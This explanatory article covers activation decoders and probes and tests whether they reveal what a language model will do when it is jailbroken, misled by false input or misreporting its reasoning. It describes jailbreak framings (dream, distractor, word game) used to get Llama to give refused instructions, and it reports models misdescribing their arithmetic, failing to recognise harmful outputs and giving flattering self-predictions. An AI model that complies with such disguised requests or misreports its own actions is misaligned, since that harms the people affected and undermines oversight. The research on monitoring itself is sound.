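# Can Activation Decoders Tell What a Language Model Will Do When the Model Is Jailbroken, Misled or Misreports Itself?

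## What does it mean to read a model's behaviour from its activations, and how can the model itself be confused?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it computes a long series of numbers, called activations, that users don't see. Because the model produces its text from these activations, they may show what it is about to do, or what it has registered, when the text does not. An activation decoder is a second language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The model whose activations it reads is called the subject model.

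Decoders would be most useful when the subject model's own account of its behaviour is unreliable. Someone may have tricked the model into writing what its developers trained it to refuse. It may have read something false, or it may give a reason for its answer that had nothing to do with how it reached the answer. Experiments can test whether decoders, and simpler tools called probes, still track behaviour in these cases, and most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

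### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what happens next in a transformer, the design that most current language models share. The model looks up a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward step transforms the result. Each step adds its output to the running vector instead of overwriting it. For token *i* at layer *l*:

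x(i, l) = x(i, l − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives typical sizes for a small model as 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, which makes about 131,000 numbers per token in the residual stream.

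What a researcher can read from a model's activations depends on the layer and the token. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the vector at the first layer encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. By the last layer, it represents the model's prediction of the next token. The computation happens in the layers between, and most attempts to read a model's state focus on those layers. A position cannot draw on later ones, so only the last token of a prompt has access to the whole prompt.

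### Why activations can hold what the output lacks

At each step a language model outputs one token, and whatever else it computed stays hidden unless later text reveals it. For example, in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found a pattern for it partway through the layers. They used the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of the words it makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Applied to code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the lens gave "ERROR".

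Activations can also encode a model's plans. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a second line rhyming with "grab it". Before the model began the line, its activations represented the concept "rabbit", the word that would end the line.

Training can also put content in a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested their decoder on models trained to play the game Taboo. Each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. The word isn't in the prompt, so before the hints start, the only way to find it is to look at the model's internals.

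Some of these examples are stronger than others. Anyone can work out "spider" from the riddle, and a good programmer would find the bug by reading the code, so in both cases the activation holds something unstated that a reader could infer from the text. It would be a stronger finding if the activation held something the text could not reveal, and the Taboo word comes much closer to that.

Readings are also incomplete. Anthropic estimates that the lens picks out a few dozen concepts at a time, which account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In its basic form, the lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token. A concept's absence from a reading is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

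### Probes and decoders

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads one property from an activation. A researcher runs the subject model over texts with known labels, saves the activations, and finds weights *w* and an offset *b* such that the score w·h + b is high when the activation *h* belongs to one class and low when it belongs to the other. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) uses such a probe for everyday moral judgements, where one sentence has a parent telling a crying baby that they love her and a paired sentence replaces "loved" with "hated". A probe takes little compute to run and outputs a single number. But a researcher has to choose the property in advance, and the probe can rely on anything that correlates with the label, even sentence length.

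A decoder answers open questions in words. Karvonen and colleagues insert activations into a prompt at placeholder positions, and the rest of the prompt asks a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Transluce, first compresses the activations into a short list of concepts that a person can inspect. With a decoder, nobody has to know in advance which property will matter. But a decoder is itself a language model, with its own knowledge and the ability to write plausible sentences. Unlike a probe, which can be wrong but cannot invent a story, it can therefore confabulate, which means making a specific claim that neither the activations nor the context supports.

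### Three ways a model can be confused

The word "confused" covers at least three situations in this literature, and they leave different things for a decoder to find.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Suppose a restaurant trains its assistant never to reveal the secret ingredient of its soup, and a customer asks for a story in which the first letters of a cook's shopping list spell out the ingredient. The assistant writes the story. Asked afterwards whether it revealed the ingredient, it misreports its own action and says it only wrote a story. Huang and colleagues describe the same pattern in jailbreaks that elicit dangerous instructions. After these attacks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, is often unable to recognise what it did, even when given its own transcript.

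False information in a prompt can mislead a model. For example, a model might name Rome as the capital of France after reading a passage that says so. (Singh and colleagues re-examine an experiment built on such conflicts between what a model learned in training and what the prompt states.) The model has done nothing it would normally refuse to do, and it may describe its own conduct accurately, but it is wrong about the world. Activations can help here only if the model still represents Paris somewhere or has registered the passage as suspect. Claude did register suspicion when it read search results that someone had planted to manipulate it, and the Jacobian lens returned "injection" and "fake".

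A model can also misreport itself. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 to get 95 using two parallel paths, one that produces a rough estimate of the sum and another that determines its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, though, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide. People do something similar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

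One episode can fall into more than one of these categories. When given a hard problem and a wrong hint, Claude sometimes works backwards from the hint and writes out steps that lead to it. The hint has misled the model, and the model has misreported where its answer came from. The categories are still worth separating, because a decoder that does well on one may be no use on another.

### Naming, predicting and explaining

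People may also want a reading for different purposes: to identify what the model is representing, to predict what it will do next, or to explain why it does it.

Naming what a model represents is hard to grade because nobody has an independent list to check against. The cleanest solution is to train a secret word into the model, or add the vector for a concept such as "lightning" to its activations, and then check whether the reading recovers it. Otherwise, the researcher has to judge whether the reading sounds right, and a good guess from the prompt would also sound right.

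Prediction is easier to grade, because it can be checked against what the model goes on to do. The decoder must use activations from the prompt alone, before the model responds. The test set must also include cases where the behaviour does not occur, because a decoder that always predicts compliance scores perfectly on prompts where the model always complied. Models choose tokens at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can produce different behaviour on different runs. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) therefore measures behaviour as a rate over repeated samples. It then estimates a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given the noise in those measured rates.

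Explaining a model's behaviour from its activations requires intervening on them. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude silently picked a sport, the lens showed "Soccer", and Claude then said "soccer". Anthropic points out that this is only a correlation, since the pattern might reflect a decision made elsewhere in the network. So the researchers replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, and Claude reported rugby. Replacing the "spider" pattern with "ant" in the riddle changed the answer from 8 to 6, and after the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" pattern in the poem, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

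A reading can succeed at two of the three tasks and fail at the third. Anthropic gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern in its activations with the "French" one. Claude then said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A reading of "Spanish" would therefore correctly name what the model represents and correctly predict that the continuation will be in Spanish, but would wrongly explain why the model continues in Spanish. There isn't always a suitable swap to test an explanation, and Huang and colleagues concede that it is difficult to design an experiment that directly tests why a model refused a request.

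### What a reading has to beat

The obvious comparison is with self-report, which is what the subject model says when someone asks about its behaviour or its reasons. Self-report turns out to be a weak opponent. Blandfort and Pawar measured twelve model set-ups from six developers on nine evaluations, covering such things as caving to a user's pushback, lying under pressure and breaking policy, and asked each model to predict its own rates. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless:

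| What the predictor had | The model, about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured record | +0.19 | +0.28 (a different model, given the same record) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |

Averaging the other models' behaviour, without querying the model in question, gave +0.53. The one reliable effect of asking a model about itself was to make the answers more flattering.

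Self-report is sometimes useful. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that one group fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did so better than other models fine-tuned to predict it. The group took this as a sign of privileged access. Critics answered that models are generally better at predicting similar models, and a model is most similar to itself. Claude did name "lightning" when researchers injected that concept into its activations. However, Singh and colleagues ran a related test on four open models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often mistook these trials for tampering with their activations, so they may notice that something is odd without knowing what it is.

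This comparison also has a problem as a test of a decoder. A researcher who collects prompts on which a model misdescribes itself has picked the cases where self-report does worst, so even a weak decoder can beat it.

The harder comparison is with another language model that sees the same text as the subject model but none of its activations. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this standard to self-report. If a model has access to its own state, it should describe that state better than a different model given the same prompt and output. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard to decoders. It calls information privileged when someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting the model from outside. Earlier work had used a set of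 factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, to show that decoders succeed. On those questions, the better of two decoding methods averaged 0.64 with Llama 3.1, and the same language model given only the text also averaged 0.64. A good score on those questions therefore cannot show that decoders read privileged information, though this result does not prove that they never do.

The harder standard applies differently to the three kinds of confusion. A second model that reads the soup story without taking part in it may well notice what the shopping list spells, in which case the activations weren't needed. With the false passage about France, any competent reader can see that Rome is wrong, but can't tell from the text whether this particular model still represents Paris. In the arithmetic case, a text-only reader has the answer 95 and an account of carrying the 1, but can't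 learn from either about the two paths that produced the sum.

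## How are activation decoders built and trained?

How researchers train a decoder largely determines whether it can report more than a careful reader of the text could. At some positions in its prompt, the decoder receives an activation from the subject model instead of the vector for a word.

In principle, an activation decoder needs no additional training. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, inserts activations into the prompt of an unmodified copy of the subject model and lets the copy write. But the copy was trained to take word vectors as input, and a vector from the middle of the network is not the vector of any word. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that a decoder with no additional training writes nonsense.

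Training a decoder requires correct answers, but nobody has a list of what activations mean. Researchers have used substitutes, which determine what the decoder learns to report: an instruction they planted themselves, the label on a film review, the next words of a web page, or the activation itself.

### LatentQA: questions about a planted instruction

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) know the correct answers to their training questions because they control what the subject model reads. They start a conversation with an instruction, called the control prompt, that tells the model to adopt a persona or pursue a goal. A user's message and a reply follow. Since the later activations ought to encode something about the instruction, Pan et al. pair them with questions about it.

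In one training example, a user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, and the assistant agrees. The user then asks if it has any thought-provoking idea it would like to discuss. The decoder must say how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer is that it presents logical paradoxes involving quantum mechanics.

A training step goes as follows:

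1. Run the subject model on the conversation and save its activations at layer 15.
2. Put those activations into the decoder at its first layer, in place of the vectors for a row of placeholder tokens.
3. Add the question after them as ordinary text.
4. Adjust the decoder's weights so that the right answer becomes more probable.

The quantity to minimise is the usual one for language models, counted over the answer only:

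loss = − Σ log p(answer token | activations, question, earlier answer tokens)

The subject model doesn't change during training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explicitly training the decoder is how LatentQA handles the unfamiliar inputs that cause problems for Patchscopes.

If the decoder always received the activations for the instruction's own tokens, it could take the shortcut of recovering the instruction's words. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore withhold those activations and pass on only the ones for the user's message, or for the message and the reply. These later activations can still hold traces of the instruction because the subject model's attention steps carry information forward. In the example, the decoder would have to find the quantum paradox in the activations for a question that mentions neither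 paradoxes nor physics.

The answers are less reliable than they look. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the replies, questions and answers for all 16,732 examples, and the subject model only processes the resulting conversations. Each label records what the instruction asked for, so it would be the same even if the subject model were inclined to ignore the instruction. The published abstract of *LatentQA* calls the dataset "pseudo-labeled". When an activation doesn't contain the expected information, training still rewards the decoder for stating it, which teaches the decoder to guess.

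### Activation Oracles: more kinds of question

Karvonen and colleagues keep this scheme but broaden the training, because they want a decoder that can answer any question about any activation. They also change how the activations go in. The prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, then the question. After the decoder's second layer, they modify the vector at each placeholder:

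h' = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here *h* is the decoder's own vector at that position, *v* is the activation from the subject model, and |·| is the length of a vector. Dividing *v* by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by |h| makes it as long as *h*. For example, if h = (3, 4), its length is 5, so v = (0, 2) gives h' = (3, 4) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, 9). An activation of (0, 200) would give the same result, because the oracle receives the direction of an activation but not its size. This scaling lets the oracle take vectors from very different sources, including the difference between two models' activations on the same prompt.

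LatentQA replaces a vector. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the decoder's vectors at the placeholder positions grew during training, 20-fold with injection after the first layer and 100,000-fold with injection after the second. They solved the problem by adding a vector of matched length instead.

Their training data has three parts:

| Training set | Examples | Typical question | Source of the right answer |
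|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | Pan and colleagues' dataset |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this sentiment positive? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens came before, or come after? | The text itself |

The classification sets cover properties such as verb tense, sentiment and whether a statement is true. In two-thirds of these examples, the oracle gets a single activation from near the end of the text. Karvonen and colleagues chose this because an oracle that gets activations for a whole sentence can often reconstruct the sentence and classify the reconstructed text (text inversion). They also varied the position by a few tokens because an oracle trained on one fixed position generalised badly.

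In context prediction, the oracle receives the activations for one stretch of text and has to produce the tokens just before or just after it. The two stretches never overlap, so the oracle has to use what the activations encode about the surrounding text and can't succeed by naming the tokens those activations came from. The task needs no labels, so the supply of examples is practically unlimited. Half of the text comes from the web and half from real conversations with chatbots.

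Training these decoders takes little compute. Karvonen and colleagues train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Training on the full mixture of about a million examples took 10 hours on one H100 chip for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 chip-hours on the newer H200 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. The version for Claude Haiku 3.5 replaces vectors instead of adding them, trains all the weights, reads one middle layer instead of three, and predicts only preceding text. A difference in results between Claude and the open models may therefore come from how the decoders were built and trained, not from the models.

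Training on a wider variety of tasks improved oracles' results on most tests, even with the same amount of data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen3-8B oracles on 400,000 examples each. One saw only system-prompt questions and classification. For the other, context prediction made up 60% of the data, which left far fewer examples of the kind of question-answering the tests required, but it still did better on most of them. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better again. Variety also made training less sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). On one test, an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 91% at its best learning rate and 65% at the next best.

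### Predictive Concept Decoders: a short list in between

LatentQA and Activation Oracles turn an activation's thousands of numbers into a sentence, and nobody can see which part of the activation produced the sentence. Huang and colleagues use their list of concepts as a bottleneck. An encoder draws up the list from the activation, and the decoder gets no other information about the activation. The encoder doesn't have access to the question, so it can't tailor the list to what is being asked.

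For an activation *a*, the encoder computes

a' = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

Each row of the matrix W_enc is a direction that represents one concept. Multiplying W_enc by *a* and adding the offset *b* gives each concept a score, much as a probe scores a single property. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_emb then turns the remaining scores into a vector the decoder can process.

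A small example shows the arithmetic. Take the activation a = (2, 1), no offset, four concepts and k = 2:

| Concept | Direction | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | yes |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | no |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | yes |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −2 | no |

At the start of training, W_emb is the transpose of W_enc, so each surviving concept contributes its direction multiplied by its score. The decoder receives 2 · (1, 0) + 2.2 · (0.8, 0.6) = (3.76, 1.32).

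That is a poor copy of (2, 1), because the two surviving concepts overlap and the first coordinate is counted nearly twice. But the encoder only has to pass on what the decoder needs, not copy the activation, and training adjusts both matrices for that purpose. Concept 2 drops out even though the activation contains it, and the decoder gets only a trace of that direction, through concept 3. In return, a person can see everything the decoder had to work with, which is concept 3 at 2.2 and concept 1 at 2.

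In the real system, the subject model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The encoder reads the subject model's activations at layer 15 and keeps 16 of 32,768 possible concepts for each token. The decoder is a copy of the subject model with a LoRA adapter, and it takes in the encoded vectors at its first layer.

Training has two stages. In the first, Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens and divide each into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens. The subject model reads the prefix and the middle. The encoder compresses the activations for the middle, and the decoder has to predict the suffix from them, token by token:

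loss = − Σ log p(suffix token t | suffix tokens before t, encoded middle)

Suppose the prefix says that a hiker has lost her map, the middle describes the weather, and the suffix says what she does next. The decoder doesn't receive the prefix or the middle as text. It can get information about the lost map only if the subject model still represents it while processing the weather description and the encoder includes it among the 16 concepts it passes on for each token. The encoder passes on 256 scores for the whole middle, while the activations contain 65,536 numbers.

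At this stage, the decoder is trained to predict the web page's actual text, which isn't necessarily what the subject model would have written. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match the subject model's own predictions. They expected this to work better, but the concepts' interpretability seemed to stop improving earlier in training.

With only the first term in the loss, nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use during a run of 72 million tokens, meaning they stopped appearing in any token's top 16. Huang and colleagues added a second term that takes concepts unused for the last million tokens and nudges the ones closest to the current activation towards it. This kept over 90% of concepts in use. An automated pipeline then wrote a description of each concept from the passages that activate it most strongly.

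More training data improved the Predictive Concept Decoder's concepts, but the gains levelled off after about 100 million tokens. Sparse autoencoders also reduce an activation to a short list of concepts, but they learn to rebuild the activation from that list instead of predicting text. With 50 concepts per token, they overtook the Predictive Concept Decoder as the data grew. Huang and colleagues suspect that predicting text may be too easy a task because it needs only a few concepts. They used the version trained on 72 million tokens in all their later experiments.

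The second stage freezes the encoder and trains the decoder to answer questions. The data comes from SynthSys, an earlier Transluce dataset of conversations in which the subject model has assumed something about the user, such as their job or marital status. In one example, the system message says that the user has "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user asks about warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The decoder receives only the concepts from the user's message and has to pick the gender that the subject model is assuming. The relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which shows that the encoder may represent a fact indirectly.

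SynthSys labels have some support in the subject model's behaviour, which is an improvement on planted instructions. The dataset includes a conversation only if the model's answers to several questions afterwards fitted the supposed assumption. Huang and colleagues trained on 78 of the 80 user attributes and tested on the other two, gender and age. With at least 36 million tokens of pretraining, their decoder did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that receives the whole activation. It did badly when they replaced its encoder's concepts with fixed ones from a sparse autoencoder, so the encoder and decoder apparently need to learn together.

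### Natural Language Autoencoders: text as the bottleneck

A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary prose as its bottleneck. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. A second model, the reconstructor, must reproduce the activation from that description alone. If the result is close to the original, the description must have contained the activation's information.

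Both begin as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a special token, and the activation takes the place of that token's vector. The reconstructor is cut off after layer *l*, the layer that the activation came from. It processes the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its vector at the last token into the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise

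L = E |h − AR(z)|²

where *h* is the activation scaled to length 1, *z* is a description that the verbalizer wrote for it, AR(z) is the reconstruction and E is the average over many activations and descriptions.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because the error can't be propagated back through the words it samples. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions for the same activation h. Each description z receives a reward of −|h − AR(z)|², where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Training then makes the higher-reward descriptions in the group more likely. No one supplies a correct description during this phase.

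To report quality, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E |h − h̄|²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation never made it through the text. Progress is slow, with the score rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. On Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning raised it from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. That is about 576 chip-hours, against 90 (on a faster chip) for the Activation Oracle of a model more than twice the size.

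The training objective does not require the description to be readable, or even to be about the activation, because any code shared by the verbalizer and the reconstructor would work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off web texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would be using at that point to predict the next word. Then they train the verbalizer to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. In early experiments without this step, some runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction score rose. The warm start alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

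In the warm start, the verbalizer learns to imitate summaries that Claude writes from the text, without access to any activations. These summaries are guesses about another model's internal processing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training on them introduces unknown biases.

A penalty then limits how much the verbalizer's writing changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the penalty measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved since the warm start, so the verbalizer has to balance better reconstruction against staying close to its original style. The penalty seems to work, at least for the amount of training anyone has tried. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse, which would be surprising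 if the information were in a hidden code. The quality of the writing did decline steadily, though.

An NLA also differs from the other designs in that it takes no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as an advantage. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, a decoder can produce a plausible yes from the question alone, whereas an NLA whose description mentions Russian had no such cue. The drawback is that the description may not mention the property the researcher is interested in.

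The reconstructor is also useful on its own because it turns text back into activations. In the rabbit rhyme example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the verbalizer's description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and adjusting related words, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the resulting vectors to Claude Opus 4.6's activations made "mouse" and "house" its most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

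Training an NLA for every version of a model would take a lot of compute, but may not be necessary. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on one model loses little explained variance when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of that model. Karvonen and colleagues rely on similar transfer when they train their oracles only on activations from the original model and then apply them to fine-tuned copies.

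### What the training rewards

LatentQA rewards a decoder for identifying the instruction given to the model. The instruction often predicts what the model will do, but not when the model disregards it, and the training data never distinguishes the instruction from the model's behavior.

More than 90% of the examples used to train Activation Oracles have a correct answer that is a fact about some text, either a label or the neighbouring words. Even when the question is "Is this statement true?", training rewards the oracle for being right about the statement, whatever the subject model believes. Too much training on one task can also make a decoder perform that task when asked to do another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained decoders to reproduce the tokens preceding an activation and then to answer questions. On one test, decoders that had seen two or three million reproduction examples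 ignored the question and reproduced tokens instead.

The first stage of training a Predictive Concept Decoder rewards whatever helps predict the next 16 tokens. Encoding a fact that the subject model represents but that doesn't affect those tokens brings no reward, so training pushes the encoder to use its 16 places for other information. The second stage comes closest to rewarding true statements about the subject model's own state, but it covers only what the model assumes about a user.

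Training rewards an NLA for any text that helps identify the activation it came from, even if the text doesn't describe that activation well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result from Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method. His decoder's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

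More training doesn't necessarily close this gap. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed NLAs for Qwen3-8B over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Every test score improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and about the method behind an answer to a maths problem. They attribute this to training replacing details that help reconstruction little with details that help it more, such as wording from the context. They also tried rewarding the verbalizer directly for true claims and penalising false ones. Fifty rounds of this at the end made the descriptions more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague.

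None of the four designs trains the decoder on a task built on jailbroken or deceptive behaviour. The chatbot conversations in the Activation Oracle data may contain some jailbreak attempts, but the oracle only learns to predict nearby words in them. Every result on a model that is jailbroken, misled or misreporting itself therefore tests whether the decoder can apply what it learned from pirate personas, film reviews or web pages to a situation its trainers never labelled.

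A decoder's failure to mention something is harder to interpret. Bazzani and Mossing list three possible reasons: the activation doesn't contain the information, the activation contains it but training doesn't reward mentioning it, or training rewards mentioning it but the decoder hasn't yet learned how. The decoder can also miss information because the activation comes from the wrong layer. For six of the secret words in the Taboo game, their standard NLA named the word more reliably when given activations from an early layer than when given activations from layer 24, the only layer it had been trained on.

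## Can a decoder tell what a jailbroken model is about to do when the model cannot?

In the most direct test of this, Huang and colleagues used jailbreaks to get Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to explain things it normally refuses to explain. They then gave their Predictive Concept Decoder the activations from the prompt and asked it what the model was thinking about. On one kind of jailbreak, the decoder named the harmful action in half of its answers, while asking the model itself revealed it less than 30% of the time, whichever method they used.

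But the prompt already named the action, so the experiment is evidence only that a decoder can report what a jailbreak asks for when the model's own short answer leaves it out. It didn't test whether a decoder can tell if the model will comply, because it included only prompts on which the attack had worked.

### How the experiment worked

Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to list 50 actions, ranging from faking a driving licence to releasing a biological agent. Llama normally refuses to give instructions for them. The researchers disguised the request for each action in three ways, based on known attacks. In the dream framing, the model has to fill in part of a story about a character's dream. The distractor framing places the harmful request among harmless writing tasks. The word-game framing sets up a storytelling game and breaks the action's name into pieces.

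That makes 150 prompts. For each one, Huang and colleagues sampled responses from Llama until GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, classified one as a successful jailbreak. They dropped the small minority of prompts that had no success after ten attempts. GPT-5-mini only had to check that the response was directly relevant to the request, so the instructions didn't need to be accurate or useful. In an example they published, the harmful part of an essay on flowers is one sentence that suggests printing fake money on a laser printer.

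The decoder received activations from the prompt, but not the prompt's text or the response. Huang and colleagues asked it for a single short sentence and tried three wordings of the question: what the assistant was thinking about, the main thing it was thinking about, or one surprising thing it was thinking about. They averaged over five sampled answers per prompt.

GPT-5-mini then sorted the answers:

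| Category | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Names the harmful action |
| Instructions | Gives steps for the action instead of answering the question |
| Refusal | Declines to answer |
| Other | Anything else |

The judge's instructions also had a category for answers that mention only the disguise, such as the dream or the flowers. To count as awareness, an answer had to state the whole action, not just some of the words in it. The judge saw every answer after the same neutral question, with no indication of which method had produced it. "Awareness" here means only that an answer states the action, not that the model knew it was doing something wrong.

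For comparison, Huang and colleagues asked Llama about itself in four ways. In the first-person version, they continued the conversation and asked the model what it had been thinking about. In the third-person version, they pasted the conversation into a new message and asked what "the assistant" had been thinking about, because the model might recognise a jailbreak more easily as an outside observer. They ran each version with and without the jailbroken response, because including it could make the model refuse to answer, and removing it could make the model respond to the jailbreak instead of the question.

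The fake-money example shows the contrast the researchers were looking for between Llama's answer and the decoder's. Asked for one surprising thing it had been thinking about, Llama answered that it was surprised it could write an essay with such an unrelated second sentence. The decoder's answer was "How to print fake money."

### What the decoders named

Results varied a lot between disguises. On average, the Predictive Concept Decoders named the action more often than either self-report or a LatentQA decoder trained on the same data. Their advantage was clearest on the dream framing, where the decoder with *k* = 16 (16 concepts per token) named the action 50% of the time and every other method stayed below 30%. Huang and colleagues describe the decoders' overall rate as similar to self-report's, and sometimes much better.

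On the word-game framing, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the score, even though the decoder had trained only on compressed activations. One possible reason is that this framing splits the action's name into pieces, and an answer counts only if it puts them all together. If the encoder drops one piece to make room for other concepts, the decoder can't name the whole action.

Widening the bottleneck from *k* = 16 to *k* = 32 at test time increased awareness, but *k* = 64 could do worse than 32. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to inputs too different from those the decoder saw in training. The best *k* therefore depended on the disguise, and someone using the decoder on an unfamiliar attack would have to choose *k* without knowing which value works best.

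A decoder can score low even when the activations contain the information. With its bottleneck removed, the Predictive Concept Decoder has the same architecture as the LatentQA decoder, and both were trained on the same text and questions. It still named the action substantially more often, so the LatentQA decoder must have missed information that was in the activations. Huang and colleagues suggest that training with a bottleneck forces a decoder to attend to finer details.

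A later paper, *When activation oracles learn not to read*, found a more extreme case in which some fine-tuned Activation Oracles failed to name a particular concept, although a linear classifier could still find it inside the oracle. These oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers. Nobody has checked whether training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves its decoder similarly unable to name harmful concepts.

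Huang and colleagues also compared decoders pretrained on 9, 18, 36 and 72 million tokens, and awareness generally grew with more pretraining. On the word-game framing, which they call the most complicated of the three, awareness appeared only at around 72 million tokens. They take the trend as a sign that the encoder learns to pass on information more efficiently.

That may be right, but the trend doesn't show what kind of information the encoder passes on. More pretraining could make a decoder better at identifying what the subject model is doing, or better at inferring what the subject model has just read, which would be enough to name the action.

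### Did self-report get a fair chance?

Several choices in the experiment could have made the model look less aware than it was. The most important is that Huang and colleagues asked it for a single short sentence. They did this because Llama's longer self-reports "contained traces of what could be awareness", often as a side remark, which made them hard to judge. The limit removed the part of the self-report where the model was most likely to mention the action. The decoder had the same limit, but long answers had been a problem only for self-report.

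The question also asked what the model was thinking about, not what it had done. If a model has just written part of a story about a dream and says it was thinking about the dream, its answer is incomplete but not false. None of the three wordings asked the model whether it had given anyone harmful instructions. Llama might well have failed that question too, but a low score on the open question doesn't show that it would have.

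A self-report can also fail for reasons unrelated to what the model registered. If Llama declines to discuss a transcript because it contains instructions for a bomb, Llama has registered the harmful content, but the experiment counts its answer as a refusal and not as awareness. Removing the response from the transcript makes such a refusal less likely, but the model may then carry on with the jailbreak.

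The same can happen to the decoder, which began as a copy of Llama and may share its tendency to refuse. A decoder may also follow the jailbreak instead of describing it, which is why there is an "instructions" category. An answer that gives steps for the harmful action reveals what the action is, but it doesn't count as awareness. The scores may therefore understate how much information the decoder extracted from the activations.

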